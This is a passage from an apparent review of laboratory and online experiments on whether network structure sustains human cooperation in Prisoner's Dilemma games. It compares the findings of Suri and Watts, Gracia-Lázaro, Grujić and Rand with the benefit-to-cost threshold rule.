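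In an earlier experiment by Cassar (2007), groups of 18 played a Prisoner's Dilemma for 80 rounds, and each player had four neighbours on average. Cooperation was lower on a small-world network than on a ring or a random network. Suri and Watts point out that the gap was about as large in the first 20 rounds as over the whole game. Groups that start with high cooperation tend to keep it, and the network can't have caused a difference that was there from the beginning.

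Suri and Watts then investigated why clustering made no difference. They gave four of the 24 places to computer players that always contributed everything or always contributed nothing, and arranged them so that nearly every person had exactly one as a neighbour. People contributed more when that neighbour contributed everything and less when it contributed nothing, but this response was about as large on the random network as in the separate groups. Links between neighbours made their contributions more alike but no higher on average, because people copied low contributions as well as high ones.

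In another set of games, the four generous players stood in two adjacent pairs. People next to two of them contributed more than people next to none, but less than people next to only one, probably because having two reliable contributors made free riding more tempting. People two steps away contributed no more than usual, so cooperation did not spread through the network, as it would have to for a cluster of cooperators to grow.

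### A grid and a network with hubs

*Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) reports the largest of these experiments, with 1,229 pupils aged 17 and 18 from 42 schools in Aragón, Spain. A computer assigned 625 of them to a 25 by 25 grid with four neighbours each, and 604 to a network on which the number of neighbours ranged from 2 to 16. The payoffs were again 7, 10 and 0. The pupils played 51 rounds with fixed neighbours, then 59 rounds in which their neighbours were reshuffled but everyone kept the same number of them.

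Cooperation fell almost identically on both networks, quickly from about 60% to about 40% and then slowly to about 30%. In the reshuffled part, it was low from the start. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016), a reanalysis of the same data, reports a final level of about 35% on both networks. Cooperation rates did not differ significantly between pupils with many neighbours and pupils with few, but there were too few hubs to conclude much about them.

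The experiment is strong evidence that the two networks gave the same result, but a weaker test of the simulations in which neighbours copy hubs for their high total payoffs. The pupils saw their neighbours' payoffs only as averages per link, to keep them from guessing how many neighbours another pupil had. A cooperating hub therefore never looked especially successful, as in simulations with averaged payoffs.

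### Moody conditional cooperators

The experimenters' main explanation is that people don't copy the neighbour who earned the most. In the 2010 experiment with 169 students, more than 70% of moves matched those of the best-scoring neighbour. But Grujić and colleagues got about the same figure when they randomly rearranged the players on the grid after the experiment, which removes any real imitation. The match is high because the best scorer is nearly always a defector, so anyone who defects seems to be copying.

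Many players were instead what Grujić and colleagues call moody conditional cooperators. If they had cooperated in the last round, they were more likely to cooperate again when more of their neighbours had cooperated. If they had defected, they were unlikely to cooperate whatever their neighbours had done, and slightly less likely when many had cooperated. Some other players cooperated more than two thirds of the time in every situation, and others defected that often. The table shows the number of students of each type in the three parts.

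| Type of player | Fixed neighbours, first time | Reshuffled | Fixed neighbours, second time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always or mostly cooperated | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Moody conditional cooperators | 125 | 92 | 91 |
| Always or mostly defected | 41 | 74 | 69 |

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found the same pattern among the pupils, both on the grid and on the network with hubs. The largest payoff difference that pupils saw among their neighbours did not predict their next move. Grujić and colleagues found the pattern again in the data from the 4 by 4 grids.

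On those grids, however, people copied the best scorer slightly more often than expected by chance. They also often switched for no visible reason, for example from cooperation to defection when all four neighbours were cooperating. Grujić and colleagues simulated unconditional imitation with as many random choices as they had measured, and cooperation was equally low with fixed and with changing neighbours. Without the random choices, the results for the two cases were very different. Frequent random choices may therefore be enough to break up clusters, even if people pay some attention to scores.

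### Why the network drops out of the model

Gracia-Lázaro, Cuesta and colleagues (2012), in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, built a model from this behaviour before the large experiment took place, and it predicted that the network would make no difference. Let y be the fraction of a player's neighbours who cooperated in the last round. In one version of the model, a moody player cooperates with probability

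- 0.345 + 0.64y after cooperating, and
- 0.224 − 0.072y after defecting.

If half the neighbours cooperated, these probabilities are 67% and 19%. The rest of the population doesn't react to anybody. Players who mostly cooperate make up 5.3% of the population and do so two thirds of the time. Players who mostly defect make up 58.6%, a higher share than in the table above, and cooperate one third of the time.

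In a well-mixed population, y equals the overall cooperation level x. If p is the fraction of moody players who cooperate, the model becomes two equations:

x = 0.231 + 0.361p

next p = (0.345 + 0.64x)p + (0.224 − 0.072x)(1 − p)

The constant 0.231 comes from the players who never react, and 0.361 is the share of moody players. If all moody players cooperate at first, x is 59%. It then falls to 49%, 42% and 38% in the next three rounds and settles at about 34%, close to the pupils' actual cooperation rate.

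Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues simulated the model with 10,000 players on a grid, a random network and a scale-free network. The final cooperation level was the same on all three and matched the well-mixed calculation. The network slightly affected how cooperation reached that level and strongly affected how earnings were spread among players.

The network does not affect the level of cooperation because the rules do not depend on payoffs. People do not copy a hub because it is successful, and defectors do not switch because the cooperators around them earn more. The probabilities are also linear in y, so only the average of y matters, apart from any tendency of cooperators to end up next to each other. That tendency stays weak because each neighbour has little influence. With eight neighbours, one more cooperator raises the chance that a cooperator keeps cooperating by only 8 percentage points.

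The model's probabilities are fixed numbers taken from one game, so it can't predict what happens when the benefit of cooperation rises. It also assumes that people react to a whole population as they react to a few fixed neighbours. Experimental results conflict on this point. On the 4 by 4 grids, people reacted the same way whether or not their neighbours changed, but in the 2010 experiment with 169 students, moody players stopped rewarding cooperation when the neighbours changed every round. The model also doesn't reproduce the slow decline in cooperation after the first few rounds, which Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues attribute to moody players who gradually give up and defect.

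In 2025, Mittal and colleagues used the measured responses to predict the cooperation level on any network, and their results support the finding of no effect of network structure. They calculate a baseline level of 28.4% for people who don't influence each other. If people respond to the fraction of their neighbours who cooperate, social influence adds about 7 percentage points on every network. If they respond to the number of cooperating neighbours, the predicted level is about 33% with four neighbours and 35% with eight. Even then, the grid and the network with hubs would have differed by only about half a percentage point, far too little for an experiment to detect.

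### When the benefit exceeds the number of neighbours

The strongest evidence that fixed networks can help people cooperate comes from Rand, Nowak and colleagues in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* (2014). They started from the rule that the benefit-to-cost ratio, b/c, must exceed k, the number of neighbours, and suspected that earlier experiments had found no effect because their payoffs were too low.

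In their first experiment, 109 Yale students played 50 rounds on rings with two neighbours each and b/c = 6, in groups of about eight. Players kept their places in seven groups and were reshuffled after every round in the other six. Cooperation stayed high on the fixed rings, with no significant trend, and declined in the reshuffled groups. The difference was significant in the second half of the game (p = 0.039).

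In the second experiment, 1,163 people recruited online played 15 rounds in groups of about 24, on rings where each person had two, four or six neighbours. Cooperating cost 10 points per neighbour and gave each neighbour 20, 40 or 60 points, so b/c was 2, 4 or 6. The ratio exceeded k in three of the nine combinations, namely 4 and 6 with two neighbours, and 6 with four neighbours. Rand and colleagues also ran these three with reshuffling.

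On the fixed rings, cooperation stopped falling in the second half of the game when b/c was above k. It kept falling in the other six combinations of b/c and k, and in the reshuffled groups with b/c above k. Cooperators on the fixed rings had clearly more cooperating neighbours than defectors did only when b/c was above k, and in those games defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators.

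People also experimented less when b/c was greater than k. Cooperators whose neighbours all cooperated switched to defection 5.1% of the time, compared with 14.1% when b/c was k or less. Random switching breaks up clusters of cooperators, which raises the b/c needed for cooperation. Rand and colleagues calculate that with 5.1% switching, b/c has to exceed 3.35 for two neighbours and 4.99 for four. The successful combinations of b/c and k in their experiment met these limits.

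The main finding appeared both in the laboratory and online, but parts of the evidence are weak. Cooperation among the 169 students took 25 rounds to level off, so the online games, which lasted 15, may have ended before a slow decline became visible. The laboratory games lasted 50 rounds, which removes this objection only for rings with two neighbours. A higher b/c also makes cooperation more attractive on any network. When Rand and colleagues controlled for the ratio, the difference in final cooperation between games with b/c above k and the others was only just significant (p = 0.047).

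### Had the earlier experiments met the condition?

For Prisoner's Dilemmas that are not donation games, Rand and colleagues replace b/c with an equivalent ratio. If mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection pays 0, the ratio is (1 + T − S)/(T − S − 1), which equals b/c in the donation game. The game played by the 169 students had payoffs of 7, 10 and 0, which give a ratio of 5.67, below the eight neighbours each student had. The ratios in the games of Traulsen, of Suri and Watts, and of Cassar were also lower than the number of neighbours.

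Two earlier experiments had met the condition and still found no stable cooperation. In the grid experiment with 625 pupils, the b/c ratio was 5.67 and everyone had four neighbours. Rand and colleagues object that it had only one group on each network and that teenagers may have experimented more. In Kirchkamp and Nagel (2007), b/c was 5 and one of the networks gave each participant four neighbours. Participants in that study had to infer the payoffs from the results, which probably also led them to experiment more.

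The first objection is only partly convincing. One group of 625 is a single independent observation, but it contains many separate neighbourhoods, so chance should affect its average much less than that of a group of 24. The second objection is plausible but untested, since we can't tell from these data whether older players would have behaved differently.

Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, responded to Rand and colleagues with a new experiment. In it, 144 people, mostly students in Brussels, played 50 rounds of a donation game on 4 by 4 grids, with b/c = 5 and four neighbours each (k = 4). Five groups saw their neighbours' scores and moves, and four groups saw only the moves. In both treatments, cooperation began at about 50% and fell to between 30% and 40% within ten rounds, although b/c was above k. Defectors earned significantly more than cooperators.

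They also found evidence that people care about scores. Players who could see that a neighbour had earned much more were more likely to switch, and the larger the difference, the more likely they were to do so. Seeing scores made people slightly less cooperative overall, since the high earners were mostly defectors. This contradicts the claim that payoffs are irrelevant, at least when people can compare them easily, though Grujić and Lenaerts note that players might be switching as an emotional reaction to inequality rather than imitating their neighbours.

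Their case against the b/c rule has two weaknesses. Without a reshuffled group for comparison, they can't show whether the fixed grid kept cooperation higher than it would otherwise have been. Also, the condition that b/c must exceed k applies only to very large populations. For 16 players with four neighbours each, the exact threshold is 7, so at b/c = 5 the theory predicts that cooperation will fail on their grids.

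The table compares the ratio in each experiment with the exact threshold for its population size and number of neighbours.

| Experiment | b/c or equivalent | Neighbours | Exact threshold | Cooperation on the fixed network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen, 16 players | 3 | 4 | 7.0 | declined |
| Grujić and colleagues, 169 players | 5.67 | 8 | 8.7 | declined |
| Grujić and Lenaerts, 16 players | 5 | 4 | 7.0 | declined |
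| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, grid of 625 | 5.67 | 4 | 4.0 | declined |
| Rand and colleagues, about 8 players | 6 | 2 | 3.0 | stable |
| Rand and colleagues, about 24 players | 4 and 6 | 2 | 2.2 | stable |
| Rand and colleagues, about 24 players | 6 | 4 | 5.5 | stable |

Rand and colleagues report stability only for the last two rows combined. The last row is also borderline, because groups in that experiment had 15 to 34 players and the threshold rises above 6 when there are fewer than 20. Still, the exact rule fits every row except the grid of 625 pupils.

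This doesn't mean that people behave like the players in the theorem, who copy their neighbours in proportion to fitness. Rand and colleagues suggest another reason the number of neighbours might matter. When b/c is above k, a cooperator with a single cooperating neighbour receives b and pays ck, which leaves them better off than if everyone had defected. People who cooperate as long as they don't lose by it would then keep cooperating with only one cooperating neighbour.

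The Brussels experiment tests this idea more directly than it tests the theorem, because breaking even doesn't depend on population size. In the experiment, a cooperator with one cooperating neighbour earned 5 points, while a defector whose neighbours all defected earned 4. Cooperation still declined, so breaking even was not enough to sustain it.

Reciprocity between fixed partners could also explain part of the result on the rings. In two of the three successful combinations, each player had only two neighbours. This is close to a repeated game between two people, where experiments have long found that cooperation can last. Rand and colleagues reply that cooperation still declined with fixed partners in earlier experiments and in their own games with low b/c. But reciprocity should also work better when b/c is higher and players have fewer neighbours, so their design can't fully separate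 its effect from that of clusters.

In Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, players who could frequently change their links dropped defectors, and cooperation stayed high.
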